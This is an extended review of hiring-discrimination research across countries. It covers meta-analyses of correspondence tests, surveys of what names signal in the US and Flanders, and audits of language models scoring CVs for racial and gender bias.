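| France | Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 0.52 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| Sweden | Middle Eastern or North African | 8 | 0.57 | 0.40 to 0.81 |
| Great Britain | Asian | 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| Canada | Asian | 7 | 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Belgium | Middle Eastern or North African | 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Norway | Asian (all Pakistani) | 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Netherlands | Middle Eastern or North African | 10 | 0.72 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
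| United States | Black | 27 | 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.96 |
| Germany | Middle Eastern or North African (all Turkish) | 5 | 0.81 | 0.58 to 1.14 |

The intervals are wide, and Germany's includes equal treatment. The comparison between France and the United States is more precise, because errors in the model's baseline affect both countries' estimates alike. France's factor is 1.43, and the published standard error implies an interval of about 1.18 to 1.74. Sweden's factor is 1.30, with an interval of about 0.98 to 1.76. None of the other countries differs significantly from the United States.

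France's exact rank is less certain than its difference from the United States. When Quillian and colleagues repeated the analysis with odds instead of callback rates, Sweden matched France. When they used only experiments since 1989, Britain nearly matched France too, although only three British studies were that recent. Adjusting for results that researchers may have left unpublished hardly changed the order of the countries.

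Germany's favourable estimate may partly reflect the choice of names. Quillian and colleagues classed Turkish applicants as Middle Eastern. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a review by economists at Ghent University, counts them separately and reports a larger penalty for people of Middle Eastern and North African descent than for Turkish applicants. Part of the gap between Germany and France could therefore come from how employers treat Turkish and North African names.

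### Direction, ranking and size

The direction of discrimination is largely consistent across countries. Quillian and colleagues found that majority applicants got more callbacks than minority applicants in 25 of 26 combinations of country and minority group. The only exception was white immigrants in the Netherlands, and that figure comes from a single estimate. One could have correctly predicted from the American tests alone which side employers favour in all eight other countries.

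The result of the four-fifths test transfers between countries almost as well, but only because nearly every country fails the test. Eight of the nine ratios in the table are below 0.80, and Germany's is just above it.

The ranking of groups is only broadly similar across countries. Quillian and colleagues found significantly less discrimination against white immigrants than against Black applicants. Discrimination against Black, Middle Eastern or North African, and Asian applicants was about equal after controlling for country. A model with a separate ranking for each country fit the data worse after adjusting for its 13 extra parameters.

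That result is weaker for groups that researchers rarely tested. The data contain only one American estimate for Arab American names, a ratio of 0.36. The model predicts 0.75, based mainly on how employers treated other groups in the United States and Middle Eastern applicants elsewhere. In Belgium, the only estimate for Congolese names was 0.95, close to equality, while the ratio for Moroccan and Turkish names was 0.67. Either result could be due to chance, but the model's smooth ranking doesn't show how little is known about such cases.

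A larger meta-analysis appears to contradict the finding that non-white groups face similar penalties. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) pooled 306 correspondence experiments, 143 of them on race or national origin, with more than 900,000 applications in total. The ratio was 0.54 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.60) for Arab, Maghrebi and Middle Eastern applicants, 0.64 (0.57 to 0.72) for Black applicants and 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) for Hispanic applicants.

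The study's figures were revised before it was published in a journal in 2023. According to IZA World of Labor, the published version reports an average penalty of 29%, which Lippens cites in his audit of GPT-3.5, and a penalty of 41% for Middle Eastern and North African applicants. Discrimination against Hispanic applicants is almost non-existent.

These averages reflect differences between countries as well as groups, because researchers tested different minorities in different places. In the data that Quillian and colleagues used, 17 of the 47 Middle Eastern and North African estimates came from France, while 9 of the 10 Hispanic estimates came from the United States. A worldwide ranking that puts Middle Eastern and North African applicants far below Hispanic applicants therefore partly reflects France ranking below the United States. An auditor who applied the worldwide percentages to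 a Belgian applicant pool would mix these country differences into the comparison between groups.

The size of the penalty in one country is a poor guide to its size in another. If employers in the United States and France both called back 30% of majority applicants, the American ratio of 0.74 would mean callbacks for about 22% of Black applicants, and the French ratio of 0.52 for about 16%. Country was also the most useful predictor of the penalty's size. The full model explained 36% of the variation between results, compared with 15% without the countries and 31% without the minority groups.

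Even an accurate national average is a poor predictor of the result of a single test. The variance of the study deviation implies that about 95% of similar tests in one country would have true ratios within a factor of 1.5 of the average. The range is 0.35 to 0.78 for North African names in France and 0.54 to 1.22 for Turkish names in Germany. These ranges overlap, so a single French test could easily show less discrimination than a single German test, even if German employers discriminate less on average.

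General labour-market statistics are a poor substitute for testing for hiring discrimination. Across countries, estimates of hiring discrimination correlated at only about 0.2 with the ratio of immigrant to native unemployment. The correlation rose to 0.5 when Quillian and colleagues used the employment gaps that remain after accounting for education and other personal characteristics, but that comparison covered only 15 combinations of country and group.

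### How the differences changed over time

The French prediction of 0.52 is for the year 2000, and the difference between France and its neighbours has since narrowed. In *Trends in racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring in six Western countries* (2023), Quillian and John Lee analysed 90 field experiments with more than 170,000 applications from Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Discrimination declined in France, increased in the Netherlands and stayed roughly level in the other four countries.

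An earlier draft, *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (2022), puts the French ratio for Black, Middle Eastern and North African applicants after 2010 at roughly 0.59 to 0.67, close to the 0.68 that Dares found for North African names in 2019 to 2021. Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023) describes the recent French level as still high but in line with that of similar countries. The older finding that France differed from its neighbours therefore no longer describes French employers well.

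The trends are not very precise. When Quillian and Lee removed a single French study from the 1970s, the estimated decline stayed about the same but was no longer statistically significant, even at the 10% level. They had fewer than ten studies each for Germany and Canada.

When researchers change which groups they test, employers can also appear to have changed their behaviour. Lippens and colleagues reported a significant decrease in ethnic discrimination in Europe in their 2021 version. The later review by IZA World of Labor attributes the whole decrease to the choice of groups. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers sent proportionally more applications under European and Turkish names and fewer under Middle Eastern and North African ones than in the previous decade, so the minorities tested were, on the whole, ones that employers penalised less.

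### Running one design in several countries

Experiments that use the same design in more than one country avoid this problem, but they are rare. Quillian and colleagues knew of only one from before 2016, in which Akintola (2010) used identical procedures in Sweden and Canada. Swedish employers discriminated much more than Canadian ones, the same order as in the meta-analysis.

The GEMM project later ran a field experiment in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. According to the review *Racism in Europe*, the researchers varied both where applicants were born and where their families came from. Applicants with an African or Middle Eastern background got considerably fewer callbacks than native applicants or those with origins in another European country. However, the combined effect of birthplace and ancestry varied in important ways between the five countries.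 The experiment thus supports the finding that the direction of discrimination carries over between countries, and shows that differences between them remain even when the method is the same.

*The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination* (Veit, Arnu and colleagues, 2021) used 13,162 employer responses from this experiment to test whether applicants could reduce discrimination by describing themselves differently. Some applications contained signs of competence or warmth, the two traits that psychologists consider central to how people judge others. Signs of competence slightly raised invitation rates and signs of warmth had no effect, but neither reduced ethnic discrimination.

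Di Stasio and colleagues (2021) studied how employers treat Muslims in the same five countries. According to Verhaeghe, Fernández-Reino and Di Stasio (2024), in *Explaining and comparing ethnic and racial discrimination*, scholars increasingly regard Islam as the main dividing line in Europe, whereas American research has focused on race. An auditor who translates an American test but keeps its racial categories could therefore miss religious discrimination like that Valfort found in France.

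The most recent multi-country data come from a survey of recruiters rather than from applications to real vacancies. For *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context*, Buttler, Imdorf and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,506 recruiters in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania between November 2024 and March 2025. Each recruiter read short descriptions of six invented candidates for a medium-skilled job, such as bookkeeping clerk or sales worker, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to interview and to hire each one. This produced 15,036 evaluations.

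The descriptions stated each candidate's nationality, so the ratings compare better with a model audit that also states nationality than with one that changes only names. The researchers also held constant several conditions that usually vary between national tests. Every candidate had a work permit and two years of experience in the country, and the recruiters knew that enough people had applied.

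Some differences remained even in this harmonised design. Every country's survey included native and Ukrainian candidates, but the third nationality was Syrian in Germany and Norway, Nepali in Romania and Belarusian in Poland, so only the ratings of Ukrainians are comparable across all four. The candidates' qualifications also differed. Those applying for an office clerk's job had vocational training in Germany and a bachelor's degree in Norway.

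Language and education also complicate comparisons within each country. Immigrant candidates were either upper-intermediate or proficient in the local language, and had a degree or diploma from either the host country or their home country. Native candidates always had full command of the language and local qualifications. To isolate the effect of nationality, an analyst has to compare native candidates with immigrants who are proficient in the language and have local qualifications.

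The paper presents the data but does not estimate how much the recruiters discriminated. Any estimates from these data will describe what recruiters said they would do, and researchers disagree about how well such surveys predict what employers actually do. The recruiters came mainly from commercial survey panels, so they are not a random sample of recruiters in their countries.

### Proposed explanations

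Nine countries are too few to distinguish between explanations statistically, because France and Sweden differ from the others in many ways. Quillian and colleagues therefore offer most of their explanations as conjectures, some better supported than others.

The amount of information in an application could explain Germany's low estimate. An employer who can see an applicant's school grades and training reports has less reason to guess at their abilities from their name. Quillian and colleagues found about 16% less discrimination, measured by R, in jobs that required a degree, and they suggest that graduates' CVs contain more detail. They also point out that German landlords do not discriminate less than landlords elsewhere, so a lack of prejudice probably does not explain the low hiring figure.

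The experiments that added information directly give this idea less support. Signs of competence did not reduce discrimination in the GEMM countries, and neither did personal details in the Netherlands, but a fluency statement did in France. Information may reduce discrimination only when it addresses an employer's specific doubt. Official grades might do this where a self-description does not. To test this, researchers would have to send the same employers applications with and without the German documents.

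Photographs are more common on first applications in Europe than in the United States, and they could make an applicant's origin more obvious. Quillian and colleagues found that R was about 12% higher when actors applied in person than when researchers sent written applications, which would fit with origin being more obvious in person. But the actors knew the purpose of the study, which may have affected their behaviour. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a photograph.

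Differences in written law explain little of the variation in hiring discrimination within the European Union. In 2000 the EU required all its members to adopt similar rules against racial discrimination, yet estimates of hiring discrimination still differed greatly between France and Germany. The rules also did not bring a general decline. Zschirnt and Ruedin (2016) compared tests in EU countries before and after 2000 and found more discrimination afterwards. Quillian and colleagues criticise that analysis for treating 624 results from 42 studies as independent, which makes its findings look more certain than they are.

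Enforcement and monitoring are more plausible explanations for the differences between countries. American employers face lawsuits, and many have to report the ethnic composition of their workforce. France bars most official measurement of ethnicity, and Sweden leaves oversight largely to employers and unions. These differences fit the high French and Swedish estimates, but Germany has a low estimate and constrains employers differently, through its application documents and training system. Discrimination in France also fell while the state still did not collect ethnic statistics, so monitoring may help but cannot be the only cause.

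A country's history of slavery or colonialism does not predict its level of hiring discrimination. Sweden had few colonies but high estimated discrimination, while the United States had a large enslaved population but a comparatively low estimate. Quillian and colleagues think that a shared history of white supremacy may explain why non-white applicants are at a disadvantage everywhere, which is a separate question from why the level of discrimination differs between countries.

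Some theories hold that employers discriminate more when they feel threatened by immigration or a weak economy. Quillian and colleagues tested this with local figures for unemployment and the immigrant share of the population. Neither significantly predicted discrimination or accounted for the differences between countries. Being born abroad also made no significant difference to applicants once the model accounted for their ethnic group.

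There is better evidence that political events change how employers treat particular groups. Quillian and Lee found that R for Middle Eastern and North African applicants was about 40% higher in 2001 to 2010 than in the 1990s, enough to turn a discrimination ratio of 0.80 into 0.57. They link the increase to the attacks of 11 September 2001, later attacks in Europe and the wars that followed. The timing fits this explanation, but much else changed over those years. They also cite Gorzig and Rho's study of the Minneapolis area, where discrimination against Somali immigrants increased after Donald Trump's election in 2016, especially in jobs involving customer contact.

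## Surveys of what a name tells people in different countries

An audit that swaps names can detect ethnic discrimination only if the recruiter or model associates each name with the intended group. Researchers can check this beforehand with a survey. They take common names from sources such as birth records or a census, show them to people who know nothing about the experiment, and ask which origin each name suggests. They may also ask about gender, age, social class or religion. A name's recognition rate is the share of respondents who infer the intended group, and researchers drop names with low rates.

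Names with low recognition rates can make discrimination look smaller than it is. If employers who don't recognise the group treat the applicant like a majority applicant, then

Measured callback gap = recognition rate × callback gap among employers who recognise the group

Suppose that second gap is 10 points. A test will measure a gap of 8 points if 80% of employers recognise the group, but only 3.5 points if 35% do. Equally prejudiced employers in two countries could therefore produce quite different results.

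In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) reviewed correspondence tests that used names to signal race and found that only 17.5% had pretested the names. More than twice as many reused names from well-known earlier work, mainly a 2004 American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan.

### Recognition and side signals in the United States

Between September 2014 and August 2015, Gaddis showed 7,881 Americans first names, some with a surname and some without, and asked which race or ethnicity they associated with each. Respondents identified Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time without a surname. The rate rose to 82.5% with a typically Black surname, such as Washington, and fell to 66.5% with a typically White one, such as Becker. Respondents identified White first names with White surnames as White 92.4% of the time.

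Recognition also depended on social class. In New York birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, for each name. But 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. Respondents recognised 91.8% of Black names from the least educated quarter of mothers and 59.5% from the most educated quarter. An auditor who keeps only the most recognisable Black names will therefore tend to select names that also suggest a poorer background.

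Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, measured such side signals directly. In three surveys in 2021, 4,026 people in the United States rated 600 full names for race, education, income and citizenship. Some respondents did not identify even the best names as expected: 93.1% identified Thomas Wagner as White, 91% Wei Li as Asian, 89.1% Lakisha Jackson as Black, and 87.5% Julio Perez as Hispanic. Respondents also assumed people with Black and Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a White name.

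A low score for Julio Perez could therefore reflect an assumption about his right to work. Crabtree and colleagues advise researchers who want to isolate race to use several names per group and choose names that match on the other attributes. But if employers reject Black applicants partly because they assume those applicants are poor, using names that don't suggest poverty will hide some of the discrimination.

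### Recognition and side signals in Flanders

Flemish respondents usually noticed only that a name was foreign. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* (Martiniello and Verhaeghe, 2022) reports an April 2021 survey of 990 people of Belgian origin living in Flanders. Each respondent rated ten of 180 names. The table covers the 100 names whose first name and surname shared an origin.

| Origin of name | Correctly classed as Belgian or not | Country named correctly | Gender recognised | Seen as religious | Seen as highly educated |
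|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 79.5% | – | 93.8% | 11.5% | 39.1% |
| Moroccan | 98.9% | 34.0% | 80.1% | 45.8% | 17.7% |
| Turkish | 98.7% | 34.5% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 19.0% |
| Congolese | 98.6% | 11.4% | 70.9% | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| Polish | 98.5% | 35.0% | 90.4% | 31.1% | 25.1% |

The rates near 99% are somewhat inflated because Martiniello and Verhaeghe counted every answer except "Belgian" as correct for a foreign name, including "don't know". The rates for naming the country are low partly because "Morocco" is a more specific answer than "Black" or "Hispanic" in the American question. But fewer than half of respondents correctly placed the Moroccan, Turkish and Congolese names outside Europe, even though that category is much broader.

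If Flemish employers interpret names in the same way, a correspondence test there mainly measures a penalty for seeming foreign. Martiniello and Verhaeghe therefore question studies that rank minority groups using names alone. The same doubt applies to the Dutch experiment with 35 minorities, unless Dutch employers are better at telling the groups apart. Martiniello and Verhaeghe recommend adding other signals of origin, such as languages or leisure activities, to the CVs used to test employers.

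Recruiters may recognise names more often than the general public. Respondents with at least a master's degree did so more often than those with no more than secondary education, and recruiters see many more names than most people do. The respondents were also not a random sample, according to *Different names, different discrimination?*, a later study of rental discrimination based on the same survey.

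Some names did not even signal gender reliably. All respondents who rated Yusuf Yüksel identified it as a man's name, but only 13.2% identified Sevgi Gül as a woman's. An auditor who used names like Sevgi Gül might find no gender gap among Turkish applicants only because employers could not tell the women from the men.

Pairing a Belgian first name with a foreign surname changed how religious and how educated respondents thought the person was. They saw 31.3% of mixed Moroccan names as religious, compared with 45.8% of fully Moroccan names, and 25.3% as highly educated, compared with 17.7%. Valfort's French experiment found a large penalty for practising Muslims, so the choice of first name could alter the result of a European audit even when the surname stays the same.

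### American lists and European applicants

The American name lists leave out most of the groups that European researchers want to test. Gaddis chose names for Black, White and Hispanic Americans, such as DaShawn, Tanisha, Claire and Jake. Crabtree and colleagues added names for Asian Americans. The Flemish survey included the names Mohamed Abdelaziz, Yusuf Yüksel, Gaetan Ndlandu and Anna Zamojska. An auditor who translates a CV into Dutch but keeps the name Lakisha Jackson learns how a model treats a Black American in Antwerp, but little about how it treats applicants of Moroccan or Turkish descent, who are far more numerous.

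A few names on the American lists also occur in European tests, but with a different meaning. Gaddis classed Rasheed as a Black name because most New York mothers who chose it were Black. In the Netherlands, Blommaert used a variant spelling, Rashid, in the title of her study as an example of a minority applicant's name, and a news report on the test in The Hague used Rachid in the same way. These examples don't show how recruiters understood the name. Gaddis's list also contains Aisha, Hakim and Kareem, and an auditor would need to survey local people before using them in Europe.

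Some Flemish respondents also thought that the Belgian names were Dutch or French, and Martiniello and Verhaeghe point out that people in the Netherlands and France might well consider the same names their own. A name that signals the majority in Antwerp could do so in Rotterdam too, so a list of names may transfer between neighbouring countries for one group but not for another. The surname Lee is even more ambiguous because it is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

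European researchers have recently built local lists of names. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of a Dutch street language, used the most common names among Dutch-born people whose parents or grandparents were born abroad, and a native Dutch list of popular names from each decade between 1960 and 2010. The researchers pretested both lists for perceived background, gender, age and class, then selected names that differed as little as possible in anything but background.

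A first name can suggest a person's age because names go in and out of fashion. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of CVs that language models write in German, uses 40 German and Turkish names, with first names taken from statistics for people born in 1985 to match the applicants' stated age. The man and woman in each pair share a surname, so that a comparison by gender does not depend on the family name.

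### How models infer origin from a name

Language models can be better than local people at identifying where a name comes from. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, thousands of names and a list of 99 nationalities. With a simple prompt, the model chose the right nationality 76% of the time, and its wrong answers were often from the right region. It did worse on nationalities that were rarer in the data. The Flemish respondents named the right country for about a third of Moroccan, Turkish and Polish names, but they rated different names and had no list to choose from, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

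Still, a model may well distinguish between Turkish and Moroccan applicants even when a Flemish recruiter notices only that their names are foreign. Martiniello and Verhaeghe's objection to comparing minority groups would then apply less to audits of models. A model could also disadvantage one of these groups in a way that local employers do not, and field experiments would not detect it.

Models vary considerably in how accurately they infer race from names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models on the full names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters who had reported their own race. GPT-4.1-mini correctly identified 90.6% of White voters but only 48.9% of Black voters, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified 88.4% of White voters and 81.7% of Black voters. If an auditor used ordinary names like these, GPT-4.1-mini might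 show a smaller racial gap than Gemini 3 Flash simply because it misidentified applicants' race more often.

Lebanese names were harder for the models to classify. When Dasanaike had them sort voters into seven religious sects, overall accuracy ranged from 31.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash, a small openly available model, to 64.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names overlap with those of other Christians. Dasanaike did not test names from any Western European country.

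These studies compare a model's answers with people's actual nationality or race, but the equivalent of a name survey would compare them with what local people assume from a name. *AgentFairBench* (2026) had ten volunteers and a panel of models rate the same 30 American names, and the two groups agreed almost completely on race and gender. Both also associated Hispanic names with being born abroad. The models associated Black names with lower social status more often than the volunteers, who did so in 56% of their ratings. Ten raters are too few to establish whether models share people's assumptions about names even in the United States, and a European audit would need the same comparison with local raters and local names.

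A correct answer also shows only that a model can infer origin when prompted. Only an audit can show whether that inference affects the model's score for a CV.

### Name frequency and tokenization

Two names that people interpret the same way can still reach a model in different forms. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common name such as Emily may be a single token, while Emilee is split into "Emi" and "lee". An and Rudinger's *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) showed that White men's names were more likely to be single tokens in two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and that single-token names generally appeared more often in text used to train such models.

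Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, found the same imbalance in newer models. They ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Among the more common names, 47.2% of White names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black names. Differences in the names' frequency and length did not fully explain the imbalance.

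They then tested whether tokenization was linked to how three small models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B) processed the names. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching each pair on race, gender, frequency and length. Partway through each model's computation, they measured how likely it was to produce various adjectives about a job applicant and combined the results:

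Score = sum over all adjectives of (probability of the adjective × its weight)

Weights ran from −5 for the most negative adjectives to 5 for the most positive. On the hiring task, single-token names scored 0.072 higher on average (95% interval 0.055 to 0.091), and the difference appeared within every combination of race and gender. But the difference had reversed by the models' final output, so it does not show that applicants with single-token names would get more interviews. Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name appeared in the training data, and that frequency may explain both the tokenization and the difference in scores.

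The names came from Florida, so the size of any such effect for Moroccan or Turkish names in Europe is unknown. Such an effect could contribute to the score differences between names of the same group in Lippens's data. Auditors can at least count the tokens in each name beforehand and choose lists with similar counts.

### Whether removing names solves the problem

Public-sector recruiters in Australia already remove names, gender and nationality from applications. An employer could likewise hide names from the model, but the rest of a CV can still reveal a person's background, as Gaebler and colleagues found with real American applications.

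Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models identified the applicants' ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure when it saw all these details or the languages alone, and 0.13 when it saw none. Deleting the languages as well as the names might therefore hide ethnicity, but Tan and colleagues always removed the languages last, so they never tested whether the other details were enough to reveal it.

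Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, ran that test in Australia. They wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 620 versions of them, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed in a short section on community work and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine openly available models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the faintest cues. The average depends heavily on how many obvious cues the researchers included, but deleting names and languages did not hide an applicant's origin.

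Identifying candidates' backgrounds had no detectable effect on screening. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, and most of the models shortlisted everyone. The CVs met all of the job's mandatory requirements, so the test could easily miss bias against borderline candidates.

Chen and Xiao also found that an audit can create the appearance of bias. When they made models choose between two CVs without allowing ties, the selection ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The models were mostly choosing whichever CV came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

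Tan and colleagues found that CVs suggesting Chinese or Caucasian applicants generally ranked above those suggesting Malay or Indian ones. They allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders, so Chen and Xiao's criticism does not explain this result, but the languages stated on the CVs might. When Tan and colleagues changed only the stated language, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

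Deleting languages from CVs would often be impractical for European employers. Most of the Flemish vacancies in Lippens's sample mentioned at least one language, so a recruiter needs to know which ones an applicant speaks. An employer could hide only the languages a job does not require, such as Arabic or Turkish, but this would also hide a skill that might help the applicant.

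## Audits of language models in English with American names

Audits that use English CVs and American names differ on which group the models favour, and much of the difference comes from the choice of model and task.

### Early audits of embeddings and scores

The best-known early result is a preference for White names. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used three embedding models to rank CVs by their similarity to a vacancy. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests, and women's names did significantly better in only 11.1%. These percentages do not measure the size of the advantage. If each test combined one model with one of the nine occupations, White names did significantly better in 23 of 27 tests.

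The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main comparison, White names appeared more often in ordinary text than Black names, in line with the US population. Wilson and Caliskan found that matching names on frequency in a different way could change which race the models favoured in most tests. All three models were built on Mistral-7B, so the results are weak evidence about models from other developers.

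Audits that asked chatbots to score applicants found a different pattern. Gaebler and colleagues ran their paired audit with Texas teaching applicants on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all available by April 2024. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. Telling GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's anti-discrimination guidelines did not remove the pattern. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the advantage for women and non-White candidates as slight.

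An and colleagues (2025) found that race and gender interact. They gave about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned qualifications to two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3-70b, and asked for scores from 0 to 100. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, all five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, compared with those of White men, were:

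- 0.379 points higher for Black women
- 0.223 points higher for White women
- 0.303 points lower for Black men

An audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences, because the advantage for Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Black candidates scored on average only 0.074 points below White candidates. The differences by race and gender are small on a 100-point scale, but many scores lie close to any cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. The discrimination ratio for Black men was therefore about 0.96.

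GPT-3.5 therefore favoured Black applicants in one audit and penalised Black men in another. Audits can disagree even when they test the same version of the model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two CV-screening audits of the version dated 13 June 2023. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

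### Fourteen models and the same vacancies

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same applications to 14 models from eight developers. They used about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies in the United States, chosen to match the large employers in an earlier field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. For each vacancy they made four pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, which gave 24,024 pairs. Each model, in the role of an HR manager, read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the applicant for a telephone interview.

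The gender test compared men and women of the same race in 48,048 pairs. In the table, a positive gap means that the model favoured White names over Black names, or men over women. The callback rate comes from the race test. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.

| Model | Released | Callback rate | Race gap in points (95% interval) | Gender gap in points (95% interval) |
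|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
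| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.22) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
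| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. The results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. An employer who audited GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt would have been wrong about the direction of both the racial and the gender bias.

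The four-fifths result for race was more stable, because all 14 models passed easily. GPT-3.5-turbo called back about 92.1% of applicants with White names and 89.9% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.98. Gao and colleagues write that the model reproduces the discrimination found in field experiments, since its gap of 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues measured among large American employers. That holds only for the gap in percentage points, since employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment called back applicants with White names 50% more often than those with Black names, a ratio of 0.67.

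GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio is so close to 1 partly because it accepted nearly everyone. The odds of acceptance for applicants with Black names were about 0.77 times those for applicants with White names. If that odds ratio stayed the same but the model accepted only 20% of White applicants, the ratio of acceptance rates would fall to about 0.81, close to the 0.8 threshold. Claude 3 Haiku called back only 25% of applicants in the gender test. At that low rate, its gap of 5.8 points implies a ratio of about 0.79 for men compared with women, which would narrowly fail.

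The design has some weaknesses. The vacancies were real, but the models saw only the firm, job title, location and date, so they had no requirements to compare with the profile. GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was supposed to be the same, and the paper does not explain the difference. The most important weakness is that only one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023, so the case for a reversal between generations depends heavily on it. That model favoured women in the scoring audits.

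### Whether post-training reversed the gap

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In their account, the original training text reflects the advantages White applicants have in real labour markets, developers' early efforts to remove that bias overcorrect, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the methods improve. The race gaps in OpenAI's models fit this sequence, at +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training meant to correct bias, and An and colleagues list it as a possible cause alongside the original training text.

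A sequence of releases can't establish this, because developers change the training text, the size of the model and much else at the same time. Release date also doesn't determine the gap by itself. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, yet the first had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the second had almost none.

Comparing a base model (the model before post-training) with its finished version on identical applications would give better evidence. If the hypothesis is right, most developers' base models should favour White names and their finished versions should not. If base models already treat the groups equally or favour Black names, the cause must lie before post-training. An even stronger test would be to train one base model twice, with and without the material on discrimination, and compare the results.

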